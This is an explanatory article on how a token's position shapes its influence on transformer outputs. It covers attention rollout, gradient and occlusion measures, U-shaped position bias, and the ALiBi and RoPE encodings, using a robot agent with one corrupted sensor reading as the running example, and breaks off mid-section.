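# How a token's position affects its influence on transformer outputs, and how long a corrupted observation keeps acting

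## How a transformer reads its history, and how influence is measured

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, such as the words of a text or the sensor readings of a robot, and computes an output at each position. Almost all large language models are transformers. Engineers also use transformers to run agents, which are programs or machines that repeatedly observe and act. Such an agent keeps its past observations in a list and runs the list through the network whenever it needs an action. How much an entry changes the output depends on its content, its position in the list and the length of the list.

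This matters when an entry is wrong. If a sensor fails for an instant or somebody tampers with a single message, the agent's history then contains an error among true entries. How many later actions the error can spoil, and whether anyone can prove a limit in advance, both depend on how influence varies with position.

### One false reading at step 20

The case to keep in mind is a robot on a task of several hundred steps. At step 20 its range sensor reports a clear aisle where a pallet stands. Every other sensor reading is correct. (A software agent that gets one wrong number back from a database at step 20 has the same problem.)

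*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent of this kind. Each time step adds three tokens, which are the units of the transformer's input (in a language model, a token is usually a piece of a word). One token encodes the reward the agent should still collect, one the observed state, and one the action. The network reads the tokens up to the newest state and predicts the next action. The agent carries it out, and the program appends the new tokens and removes any older than the last K time steps. The context is the sequence of past tokens the model can read when it produces an output, and the context window is the most it can hold. Chen and colleagues used K = 30 for three of their four Atari games and K = 50 for Pong.

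With K = 30, the false reading from step 20 is an input to the thirty decisions at steps 20 to 49. Its lag, the number of steps since the agent received it, grows from 0 to 29. At step 20 it is the newest token in the context, and by step 49 it is the second-oldest. So if either end of the context carries extra weight, the false reading will have that extra weight at some point. Agents that run on language models have far longer windows, so the reading may stay in the context until the task ends.

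Other models also reread old observations. Atari agents, for example, commonly take in a stack of recent frames at each step, four by default (*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, 2025). Recurrent networks compress the past into a running memory, and a corrupted observation can keep affecting them too. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025), noise in one past observation shifted a recurrent agent's later estimates of how good each action was, which changed the action it ranked first.

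Still, an observation can be in the input without affecting the output. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) compares agents that saw only the newest sample of a signal with agents that saw the last 32, which held enough information to estimate a hidden variable in the task. After ten million training steps, the two groups responded to the signal with practically the same strength. The benefit of the longer window varied with the implementation, so the result doesn't establish a general rule about memory. But it does show that an observation's influence has to be measured and can't be inferred from its presence in the context.

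### From tokens to an output

Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, set out the components exactly. The network first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and usually brings in information about the token's position as well (a position encoding). The vectors then pass through attention heads, the components that move information between positions. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The inner product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$, divided by the square root of their length $d$, is the logit $s_{ij}$. The softmax function turns these raw scores into attention weights, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

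$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{u \le i} e^{s_{iu}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

The attention weights computed at one position are positive and add up to 1, so increasing the weight on one token reduces the total weight on the others.

The sums stop at $i$ because the causal mask sets the logit of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. The robot's false reading can therefore alter internal states only at its own position and later ones.

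A residual connection carries each position's old vector past the attention step unchanged and adds the heads' combined output to it, so attention does not overwrite what the position already holds. A small network then processes each position separately, with its own residual connection, and normalisation steps control the size of the vectors. These steps make up one layer. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) examines ten language models with between 28 and 80 layers.

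In a transformer with more than one layer, old information can also reach the output indirectly. In the first layer, the position for step 30 may take in some information from the false reading at step 20. In the second layer, the position for step 45 may take in some of that information from step 30. Step 45 can therefore depend on step 20 even if it gives step 20 almost no attention. Relay is influence that reaches the output this way, through later tokens whose internal states have absorbed information from an earlier one.

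### Attention weights and attention rollout

Influence, in the sense that matters for the robot, is how much the model's output changes when a given past token changes. The attention weight is a tempting substitute, since the model computes it anyway. A head with two tokens and one-number values shows what goes wrong. Token A has logit 2.2 and token B has logit 0, so the softmax gives A a weight of about 0.9 and B about 0.1. Let A's value be 0.01 and B's value 1. The output is

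$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.109 .$$

A receives nine tenths of the attention but supplies less than a tenth of the output. Doubling A's value raises the output to 0.118, while doubling B's raises it to 0.209.

Trained models contain heads like this. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, ran 992 passages from Wikipedia through the language model BERT and recorded the length of each weighted vector alongside the bare weight. The separator tokens that mark the end of a paragraph drew very large weights and contributed little, because their vectors were short. For these tokens the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary words. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) gives the general argument: the output of a head can be no longer than the weighted sum of the lengths of its value vectors, so a head that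 spends its weight on tiny vectors adds next to nothing, and the residual connection passes the old state on almost unchanged. (Tokens that attract attention whatever their content are attention sinks.)

Corrupting token A can still change the output. If the corruption changes A's key so that its logit falls from 2.2 to 0, both weights become 0.5 and the output rises from 0.109 to 0.505, although A's own value is as small as before. The output changes because some of the weight that A held moves to B. Neither the attention weight nor the length of the weighted vector measures this effect, although the length is the better measure of what a token *contributes*.

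Attention weights in higher layers are also hard to interpret as influence, because the states they apply to are already mixtures of many tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. For 2,000 test examples, they compared the attention weights with the effect of blanking out each word in turn. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer and between −0.11 and 0.29 in the five layers above it.

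Their remedy was attention rollout, which follows the weights back to the input. For each layer one averages the attention matrix $A$ with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual path, and then multiplies the results over all layers:

$$R^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2} I + \tfrac{1}{2} A^{(l)}, \qquad P = R^{(L)} \cdots R^{(2)} R^{(1)} .$$

The entry $P_{ij}$ is the estimated share of input token $j$ in the final state at position $i$. At the top layer, rollout had a correlation of 0.71 with the blanking scores, much higher than raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema also compared rollout with gradients, using a different model on a sentiment task, and found a correlation of only 0.13.

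The measured influence depends strongly on that factor of one half. In an example with two tokens and two layers, the mask lets the first token attend only to itself, while the second splits its attention evenly between both tokens in each layer. Multiplying the bare attention matrices gives the first token a share of 0.75 in the second token's final state. With the half-and-half mixture, the share is 0.44. Only the assumed strength of the residual path differs between the two calculations.

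Abnar and Zuidema worked without a causal mask and warned that under one, rollout would lean towards the earliest tokens. Herasimchyk and colleagues found that it does. They compared rollout's profile of influence over positions with a profile measured by gradients. They defined the distance between two profiles as how far influence would have to move on average, as a fraction of the context's length, to turn one into the other. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the distance was 0.62 for rollout without the residual path and 0.60 for the half-and-half version. It fell to 0.09 when they estimated the strength of the residual path in each layer from the model's activations.

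So rollout can get the broad shape right if the mixture is measured first, but it is still only a model of the flow through attention. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "influence" only for what the rollout calculation encodes, not as a claim about the exact hidden states. Rollout also takes the attention matrices as given, so it cannot detect a corruption that acts by changing them, as in the example of token A.

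### Changing the input and watching the output

The remaining measures perturb something, at least on paper. The gradient norm, or Jacobian norm when the output is a vector, asks how fast the output moves when one token's embedding moves slightly. Herasimchyk and colleagues compute

$$g_j = \left\| \nabla_{e_j} P(y \mid x) \right\|_2 ,$$

where $e_j$ is the embedding of token $j$ and $y$ is the token the model considers most likely after the input $x$. Theorists like this kind of measure because they can bound it layer by layer. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) does so for the last token's output, with bounds from Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, who showed that decoder-only transformers, the type with a causal mask, can lose sensitivity to particular input tokens.

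A gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, but an observation error can be large, such as reporting a clear aisle where there is a pallet. If the model assigns 99.9 per cent probability to its next action, the probability curve is nearly flat and the gradient is close to zero, even though a large enough error could still change the action. The gradient's norm also measures the effect of a change in the most damaging direction, which a real sensor fault may not follow.

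Blanking out a token avoids the first problem. Abnar and Zuidema replaced one word at a time with a marker for "unknown" and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. Herasimchyk and colleagues set the embedding to zero, left the positions and the mask unchanged, and recorded the change in the score of the originally predicted token. But a zero vector is a strange input, and its effect may not resemble that of a plausible false reading. Redundancy is a worse problem. If the readings at steps 19 and 21 also show the pallet, removing the one at step 20 may change nothing, while a false reading at that step would contradict its neighbours and might change the output a great deal. For the robot, it is better to substitute the actual false value for the true one, though the result applies only to that value.

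Gradients and blanking give similar results on average. Across the ten models, their profiles were 0.06 apart on the same distance scale, and both ranked the three versions of rollout in the same order. But both profiles are averaged over many texts and then rescaled to sum to 1, so they show how influence is divided among positions but do not show whether changing one token is enough to alter an action.

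To follow an early change over a long stretch, one can run the model twice. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, took two prompts $x$ and $x'$, followed both with the same human-written continuation, and recorded the difference between the internal states at layer $l$ and time $t$:

$$D_l(t) = h_l^{(x')}(t) - h_l^{(x)}(t) ,$$

where the superscript marks the prompt that opened the run.

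The prompts differed by as little as one word or as much as two unrelated sentences. A difference between vectors has no natural scale, so Xiang compared it with the spread of states across different continuations. Attention weights alone were a misleading proxy here too. The equivalent for the robot is to compare a run that has the true reading at step 20 with a run that has the false one, with identical tokens from then on.

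The runs share the same continuation to isolate the memory of the prompt. If each run wrote its own text, a difference in state at step 45 might simply be a response to different text. Fixing the text leaves out influence through consequences, which travels through the actions, text or changes in the world that the corrupted token caused. If a robot wrongly judges the aisle to be clear and drives into it, its camera shows a different scene from step 21 onwards. Xiang expects that when a model generates freely, a prompt's late influence travels mainly through the text it has caused. For a robot, influence through consequences could easily be larger than influence through memory.

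Task accuracy by position gets more attention outside the specialist literature than any other measure. Experimenters place a needed fact at various depths of a long text and count correct answers. When accuracy drops for facts in the middle, the model is said to be "lost in the middle". These tests measure performance, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave its exact connection with influence to future work. A token can strongly affect the output without making the answer correct. The tests also use facts that the model needs, whereas the robot has a reading it should ignore.

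### What a per-step certificate covers

All these measures report what happened on particular inputs. A certificate is a proof that no allowed perturbation can change the output, or lower the return (the total reward), by more than a stated amount. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, framed the problem for agents: an adversary replaces the observation with another from a permitted set, while the true state of the world stays as it is. For a policy $\pi$, the rule that maps observations to actions, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, define the per-step certificate at state $s$ as the largest $\bar\varepsilon$ for which

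$$\pi(s + \delta) = \pi(s) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_2 \le \bar\varepsilon .$$

When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, requiring exact equality is too strict, so Zhang and colleagues bound the change in the action.

If the policy reads only the current observation, such certificates can be chained from one step to the next. Because the action at step 20 stays the same, the environment develops as it would have without the corruption, and step 21 is unaffected by it. In some settings, such as the game Pong, Zhang and colleagues could certify every action along their test runs, and therefore the total reward for those starting conditions.

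With a policy that rereads its history the argument fails, and a very small example is enough to see it. Let a robot stop whenever

$$0.1\, o_t + 0.9\, o_{t-1} \ge 0.5 ,$$

where $o_t$ is the newest reading and $o_{t-1}$ the one before. All true readings are 0, and an error can be as large as 1. An error in the newest reading, on top of a correct history, raises the sum to at most 0.1. So the robot keeps moving, and the per-step certificate holds at every single step. Now make the reading at step 20 equal to 1. At step 20 nothing happens, as promised. At step 21 the sum is 0.9 and the robot stops.

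All the certificates were correct, but the one for step 21 covers errors in the reading of step 21 and assumes a correct history, and the robot's history was already incorrect by then. The threat model in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) includes such lasting errors. Its adversary distorts each frame once, when it first arrives, and the distortion remains whenever the agent uses that frame again. Several of the paper's agents read five frames at a time, so one distorted frame entered five successive decisions. With K = 30, one distorted frame enters thirty of the robot's decisions.

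One can repair the definition by certifying that no permitted error in any slot of the window changes the current action. For a single false reading, the proof then has to hold for thirty consecutive steps, as the error moves back one time step at a time. In the toy policy, the older slot was more dangerous by a factor of nine. For a transformer, the corresponding factors depend on the mask, the residual path, the position encoding and the content of the whole context. A certificate must cover the worst case of these factors, which an average profile over a thousand texts does not give.

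## How the causal mask and residual connections favour the two ends of the context

Two of those factors, the causal mask and the residual path, are part of the architecture and have an effect even before training. One can calculate this effect by hand in a very small transformer. Stacking masked layers moves influence towards the oldest token, while residual connections keep some of it on the newest, leaving the tokens in between with the least. It is less clear how far this pattern carries over to large trained models, and papers disagree about whether it is inevitable.

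### Four tokens with uniform attention

Suppose that a context has four tokens and that each position spreads its attention evenly over everything the mask lets it read. Row $i$ of this matrix holds the attention weights of position $i$:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 1/4 & 1/4 & 1/4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The model computes its next output at position 4, so the bottom row is the relevant one. After one layer, every token has a share of 0.25 in that row, regardless of position.

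In the second layer, position 4 averages over the four positions again, but these now hold mixtures. Position 1 still holds nothing but token 1. Token 1 also makes up half of position 2, a third of position 3 and a quarter of position 4. Its share in the output is therefore

$$\tfrac14\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14\right) = 0.521 .$$

Token 4 is present only in the state of position 4, so its share is $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 = 0.063$. The shares of tokens 2 and 3 are 0.271 and 0.146.

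Early tokens gain influence because they have more paths to the output. In two layers, token 1 can reach position 4 through position 1, 2, 3 or 4, while token 4 has only one path. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that $\binom{T-1+i-j}{i-j}$ paths lead from token $j$ to position $i$ through $T$ layers. With 24 layers, token 1 has 2,600 paths to position 4, token 2 has 300, token 3 has 24, and token 4 still has one.

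Because paths differ in weight, a token's share depends on more than its path count. The share is the probability that a random walk backwards through the layers ends on that token. The walk starts at position 4 in the top layer and, at each layer on the way down, moves to a position drawn at random according to the attention weights. The mask rules out moves to later positions, so a walk that reaches position 1 stays there. With enough layers, nearly every walk ends on token 1.

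A residual connection lets the walk skip attention and stay at the same token, which happens with probability 1/2 at each layer under Abnar and Zuidema's half-and-half mixture. After two layers, tokens 1 to 4 have influence shares of 0.255, 0.193, 0.161 and 0.391, which form a U-shape. A quarter of the influence skips attention in both layers, and all of that goes to token 4. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, describes the same effect in terms of graph networks, where repeated mixing makes all states alike. Residual connections slow this down because each token adds its own state back at each layer.

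The same calculation for more layers shows how much the U-shape depends on the strength of the mixing:

| Layers | Share each layer takes from attention | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.997 | 0.003 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 0.874 | 0.092 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
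| 10 | 1/10 | 0.250 | 0.162 | 0.129 | 0.459 |

When each layer takes half its output from attention and half from the residual connection, the U-shape is already gone at five layers, where token 3 has a share of 0.109 and token 4 only 0.095. When each layer takes a tenth from attention, ten layers give almost the same profile as two layers at one half. The attention fractions add up to 1 across layers in both cases, and this total affects the profile much more than the number of layers does.

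The right arm of this U is only one token wide. If each of the thirty time steps in the robot's window is one token, and the model still has two layers with half-and-half mixing, the false reading has a share of 0.267 while it is the newest token and 0.017 one step later. Its share then rises with age, to 0.023 at a lag of 15 and 0.050 at a lag of 29, when it is the oldest token in the window. A real agent would hardly give the least weight to a reading from one step ago, so something must widen the recency advantage in trained models.

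### Collapse onto the first token

What happens to four tokens under uniform attention also happens, in the limit of many layers, under much more general conditions. Wu and colleagues studied causal attention without residual connections, and let the attention weights depend on content. They assumed that the query and key matrices have bounded size and that the value matrices, multiplied together over the layers, stay bounded too. Then no logit can grow without limit, and the softmax gives every permitted token at least some fixed weight $\epsilon > 0$. At each layer some influence therefore moves to the first token, and the mask stops it from coming back. If $P^{(t)}_{ij}$ is the share of token $j$ in position $i$ at depth $t$, then for every token after the first

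$$P^{(t)}_{ij} \le C\,\bigl(1 - (j-1)\epsilon\bigr)^t ,$$

with a constant $C$ below 1. All the influence ends up on token 1, whatever the text says.

Limiting how far back each position can look only slows this down. Wu and colleagues also analyse a sliding-window mask, under which each position reads only the last $w$ tokens, including itself. With enough layers, influence still concentrates on the first token of the whole sequence, because later tokens relay its information. With $w = 30$ and ten layers, information can travel back up to 290 positions. In an agent, this mask therefore does not confine the effect of a false reading to thirty decisions. Chen and colleagues' program does, at least as far as memory goes, because it removes old tokens from the input altogether.

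Trained models don't collapse like this. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured profiles with substantial influence at the recent end in networks of up to 80 layers, and they trace the discrepancy to the missing residual path. In their version of rollout, an attention share $\lambda_t$ that can differ between layers replaces the fixed one half:

$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)} .$$

Under boundedness assumptions much like those of Wu and colleagues, they then prove that every position keeps a positive share of its own token if the sum $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots$ stays finite as the number of layers grows to infinity, and that everything collapses onto token 1 if the sum is infinite. A residual connection alone therefore does not prevent collapse, because any constant positive $\lambda$, however small, makes the sum infinite.

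The theorem is less informative about actual networks than it looks. The proof bounds the share of token $j$ by $\exp(-(j-1)\,\varepsilon \sum \lambda_t)$, where $\varepsilon$ is $1/(n e^{m})$ for a context of $n$ tokens whose logits can differ by up to $m$ within a row. With 256 tokens, a logit range of 10 and a total mixing $\sum \lambda_t$ of 10, the bound for the last token is 0.9995, which rules out almost nothing. The dichotomy explains why depth alone does not determine the outcome, but the shape of a profile at 30 or 80 layers has to be calculated or measured.

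### The profile of an untrained network

A network with random weights is the closest real thing to the four-token example. Queries and keys are then unrelated, their inner products are close to zero, and the softmax spreads attention almost evenly. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, uses this to derive the whole profile in closed form. The matrix $M$ above is known as the Cesàro matrix, and its powers have an exact formula. For a very long context, let $x$ be a token's position as a fraction of the length, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. With $H$ layers and a constant attention share $\alpha$, the density of influence on the last position is

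$$\rho_H(x) = (1-\alpha)^H\,\delta(1-x) + \sum_{r=1}^{H} \binom{H}{r}\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}\,\frac{\left(\ln \frac1x\right)^{r-1}}{(r-1)!} .$$

Here $r$ is the number of layers in which a path goes through attention, and the binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose those layers. The $\delta$ term is a spike on the last token, produced by the path that skips attention in every layer. With two layers and no residual path, only $\ln(1/x)$ remains. It equals 3.0 at 5% of the way through the context, 0.69 at the halfway point and 0.05 at 95%. An even spread would give 1 everywhere.

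To test the formula, Chowdhury initialised the 24-layer language model Qwen2-0.5B with random weights, fed it 2,048 tokens, and measured the gradient of its summed output scores with respect to each token's embedding. Theory and measurement had a rank correlation of 0.99, which reflects the order of the positions but not the depth of the valley. Removing the model's position encoding, RoPE, left the profile almost unchanged, again with a correlation of 0.99. RoPE rotates queries and keys, but random vectors have no preferred direction, so rotating them changes nothing on average. Two versions of the older model GPT-2, which encode position differently, had a similar U-shape before training.

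This is good evidence that the U-shape needs neither training nor a position encoding, but some of the paper's descriptions overstate the effect. Chowdhury describes the middle of the context as a dead zone of order $1/(H-1)!$, which is about $4 \times 10^{-23}$ for 24 layers. That factor applies only to paths that go through attention in every layer. Paths that skip some layers contribute far more, as the paper acknowledges. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the formula gives a density of roughly $10^{-4}$ halfway through the context, compared with $10^{-26}$ for attention alone. In the untrained Qwen2 network, the measured peak was about 100 times as high as the lowest point.

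The paper's claim that the spike on the last token is of order one also holds only if attention adds little to the residual path in each layer. The spike's size is $(1-\alpha)^H$, which for 24 layers is 0.36 when $\alpha$ is 1/24 but only $6 \times 10^{-8}$ when $\alpha$ is 1/2.

The formula also deliberately omits the effect seen earlier with token A, where changing a token's key moved attention weight to another token. Chowdhury shows that this effect vanishes in a very wide network with random weights, but it remains in a trained network, where a false reading can affect the output through it.

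### Predicting the profile of trained models

For trained models, Herasimchyk and colleagues start from a condition on the attention matrices. Take any cut-off $k$, and the total weight a position gives to the first $k$ tokens must not increase from one position to the next. Roughly, later positions look at later tokens. Averaged over many texts, the matrices they used come very close to satisfying this. Under the condition they prove three results about direction:

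- With the causal mask in place, each further layer leaves the combined share of the first $k$ tokens the same or raises it.
- Lowering the attention shares $\lambda_t$ moves influence towards recent tokens.
- A position encoding that raises the scores of recent tokens has the same effect.

The actual profile depends on the balance between these forces, so they needed a value of $\lambda_t$ for every layer. They computed it from the lengths of three vectors that the model produces anyway, the state before the attention step $X^{(t-1)}$, the attention output $a_t$ and their sum $X^{(t)}$:

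$$\lambda_t = \frac{\|X^{(t)}\| + \|a_t\| - \|X^{(t-1)}\|}{2\,\|X^{(t)}\|} .$$

If attention adds a vector one tenth as long as the old state and at right angles to it, $\lambda_t$ is about 0.05, far below one half. The formula uses no measurement of influence, so the predicted profile is not fitted to the measured one.

This estimate reduced the prediction's average distance to the gradient profile from 0.62 to 0.09 across the 30 combinations of model and text collection, with contexts of 256 tokens. The individual distances ranged from 0.02 to 0.19. For the five models that use ALiBi, an encoding that lowers scores in proportion to distance, the prediction used only the mask, the fixed distance penalty and the measured $\lambda_t$, with every content-dependent score set to zero. It still came close to the gradient profile, so the average profile of these models depends little on what their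 attention heads have learned to attend to. For the five RoPE models, position could not be separated from content in this way, so the prediction used trained attention patterns averaged over the texts.

The results were less clear for contexts of 2,048 tokens. The measured mixing was still the best of the three methods for every model, with distances between 0.04 and 0.16. But for one of the ALiBi models, BLOOM with 7.1 billion parameters, the crude half-and-half rule did almost as well, at 0.15 against 0.14. The RoPE models are stronger evidence for the measured mixing, because the half-and-half rule's distances there were 0.55 or more. The result also depends on how $\lambda_t$ is estimated. When Herasimchyk and colleagues used a simpler ratio of lengths, the average distance on one text collection rose from 0.10 to 0.24.

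The two curves could still have similar shapes by coincidence, and the same paper reports a more demanding test. It multiplied the attention output in every layer of six models by 0.8 or 1.2, and predicted beforehand how the shares of the first and last 26 tokens would move. All 24 predictions had the right direction, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The predicted changes were generally too large. For BLOOM with attention reduced to 0.8, the predicted gain for recent tokens was 8.4 percentage points and the measured gain was 2.3. The predictions held attention patterns fixed, but the intervention also changes the states from which later layers compute those patterns. So the mechanism is real, but the model of it is too simple to predict how much a given change will matter.

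### Is the U-shape inevitable?

Chowdhury concludes that lower performance in the middle is "a structural inevitability of deep autoregressive transformers", while allowing that training might overcome it. That seems too strong, even for influence alone. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, argue that neither the mask nor the residual path forces a U-shape. Their measure of influence is the squared length of the loss gradient at each input position, averaged over the data and rescaled to a total of 1. (The adjoint of their title is this gradient as it passes backwards through the layers.)

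They give two counterexamples. In the first, the value matrices are zero, so attention moves nothing between positions and the mask cannot favour early tokens. In the second, the network consists only of residual connections and its predictions are scored equally at all positions. Each token then affects only its own prediction, so every position has equal influence. A residual connection preserves whatever emphasis the output already places on each position, so it favours the newest token only if the output comes from the newest position.

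Neither example gives much reassurance about agents. No useful transformer has value matrices of zero. The flat profile comes from measuring influence on the average loss over a whole text, but an agent computes its action at the end of the context, where the residual path favours recent tokens.

Huan and Yuan's example of cancellation is harder to dismiss. In it, the residual path contributes $1, \tfrac12, 1$ to the gradient at the start, middle and end of the context, and attention contributes $-1, \tfrac12, -1$. Squaring either set of contributions gives $1, \tfrac14, 1$, a U-shape, but the two sets sum to $0, 1, 0$, so all the influence is in the middle. Rollout cannot represent this cancellation because it multiplies and adds shares that are never negative. Huan and Yuan derive conditions that guarantee a U-shape, but these require the contributions at the two ends to be large enough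 to outweigh both the middle and any cancellation. One would have to check the conditions for each model, and their simulations are far too small to show whether large models meet them.

Learned attention can also remove the U-shape without any cancellation, as Herasimchyk and colleagues' own example shows. In a sequence of three tokens, suppose the last position gives 98 per cent of its attention to token 2, and position 2 gives 99 per cent of its attention to itself. This pattern meets the condition on attention matrices. With a total mixing of 2, spread over many layers, the shares of the three tokens are 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14. In practice, a head that attends to one kind of content could produce such a pattern whenever that content is in the middle. The robot might well have heads that attend to readings about the aisle, wherever they are in the window.

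The rollout calculations also leave out feed-forward layers, the small networks that process each position separately and can nonlinearly amplify or suppress what attention has brought in. Chowdhury omits them to keep the model solvable. Herasimchyk and colleagues omit them too, along with a separate normalisation term, which they argue is unnecessary because their model already fits closely. That argument is fair for the average profile, but it doesn't extend to a single context, where one feed-forward layer may react sharply to one false reading.

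### What training changes

Chowdhury compared the untrained Qwen2-0.5B network with the trained model on 200 sequences from a question-answering dataset. The U-shape remained after training but its valley deepened, with the ratio of highest to lowest influence rising from about 100 to about 1,000. The recency advantage, which had been confined to the last token, spread over the final 10 to 15 per cent of the context. The trained model therefore lacks the oddest feature of the uniform-attention model, in which a reading loses nearly all its influence after one step.

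Training also added sharp local peaks of influence. Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from unrelated documents without marking the joins. The trained model had peaks at the joins, but the untrained one did not, so the model had learned to detect abrupt changes in content. If agents do the same, a false reading that differs sharply from everything around it could have more influence than its position suggests, though Chowdhury did not test this.

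A shorter experiment tracked a newly initialized network over its first 100 training steps. Peaks appeared within about 50 steps, and the gap between the middle and the ends never narrowed. A hundred steps of one sequence each is very little training, so the experiment shows how the pattern starts but not where it would settle.

Chowdhury's explanation is that the model learns more slowly from the middle positions, because their gradient signal is weak for the same reason that their influence on the output is weak. This may be partly right, but all positions in a transformer share the same weights, so the middle has no separate weights that could lag behind. The model can often apply in the middle what it learns at the ends.

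Huan and Yuan derive an exact equation for how the profile moves under idealised training with very small steps. Let $m_s(p)$ be the share of influence at position $p$ after training time $s$, and $r_s(p)$ the relative rate at which the unscaled influence there is shrinking. Then

$$\frac{\partial m_s(p)}{\partial s} = m_s(p)\,\bigl(\bar r_s - r_s(p)\bigr),$$

where $\bar r_s$ is the average rate, weighted by $m_s$. A position gains share when its influence shrinks more slowly than average. Nothing in the equation favours the ends. Which positions gain depends on the current weights and the training data.

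Wu and colleagues studied the role of training data by training small attention-only networks to read eight labelled items and give the label of the one that matched a query. When the matching item was equally likely to be anywhere, the networks were more accurate on early items, and more so with more layers. Accuracy formed a U-shape only when the training data put the match at the first or last position, with equal probability, and only in networks with a position encoding. A network trained on the same data with a causal mask but no position encoding learned to favour the first position but not the last. Data that favoured only the beginning, only the middle or only the end produced no U-shape. These experiments measured accuracy on a toy task, so they don't contradict the gradient profiles of untrained networks. They suggest that a model's final preferences depend partly on where its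 training data put the useful information, but Wu and colleagues leave open whether ordinary text favours its two ends in this way.

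## Position encodings and recency bias

The causal mask separates earlier tokens from later ones but carries no information about distance. If the robot received the same reading one step ago and twenty steps ago, a first-layer head without a position encoding computes the same logit for both. A position encoding makes the logit also depend on the tokens' positions. Some encodings lower the logits of distant tokens by a fixed rule, while others only let the heads learn to do so.

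Early transformers added a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. This worked badly on texts longer than the training texts. In *Train Short, Test Long*, Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) trained such a model on 512-token sequences. Its predictions stopped improving about 20 tokens beyond that length and got worse after about 50. ALiBi and RoPE, the two encodings that matter most here, instead act on the attention logits in every layer.

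### ALiBi's fixed penalty for distance

ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", is the encoding that Press and colleagues proposed. It subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from every logit:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt d} - m\,(i-j) .$$

The slope $m$ differs between heads, and training does not change it. With eight heads the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, the penalty multiplies a token's unnormalised weight by $e^{-m(i-j)}$. The robot's history has three tokens per time step, so the state reading from one step ago lies 3 tokens back and a reading 29 steps old lies 87 tokens back. The factors for these distances, and for a distance of 1,000, are:

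| Slope | 3 tokens back | 87 tokens back | 1,000 tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.22 | 10⁻¹⁹ | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ |
| 1/16 | 0.83 | 0.004 | 7 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| 1/64 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1/256 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

At a distance of 1,000, the token's weight in the head with slope 1/2 is so small that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to zero. In the head with slope 1/256, the token still keeps a fiftieth of its weight. The head with the smallest slope therefore determines how far back the model can attend directly. Adding heads doesn't extend that distance, because Press and colleagues' rule for choosing slopes always ends at 1/256.

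Content can outweigh the penalty. In the slowest head, a token 1,000 positions back needs a content score 3.9 higher than the newest token's to get equal attention. In the fastest head, it would need a score 500 higher, which is unrealistic. Over the robot's short window, the slowest head's penalty is nearly the same for old and new readings, so ALiBi would do little in that head to suppress the false reading from step 20.

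Press and colleagues wanted models that could train on short texts and then run on long ones. Their ALiBi model, trained on 512-token passages, had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 19.73 on passages of that length and 18.40 on passages of 3,072 tokens. The first tokens of each passage have almost no context, and cutting a text into longer passages leaves fewer such tokens. Their analysis suggests that this explains the improvement, rather than a memory thousands of tokens long, and they attribute most of ALiBi's advantage over the older position vectors to the same effect.

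A built-in preference for recent words can also help a model learn. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, multiplied the attention weights of small language models by a factor that falls with distance. When the decay began at the most recent word, the models predicted text slightly worse than models without decay. When it began only after the most recent three to seven words, they predicted text better, consistently across repeated training runs. These models had under 14 million parameters, so the result may not hold for large ones.

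### RoPE and the claim of long-range decay

RoPE (rotary position embedding) subtracts nothing. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair $p$ turns by $g_p$ radians per token:

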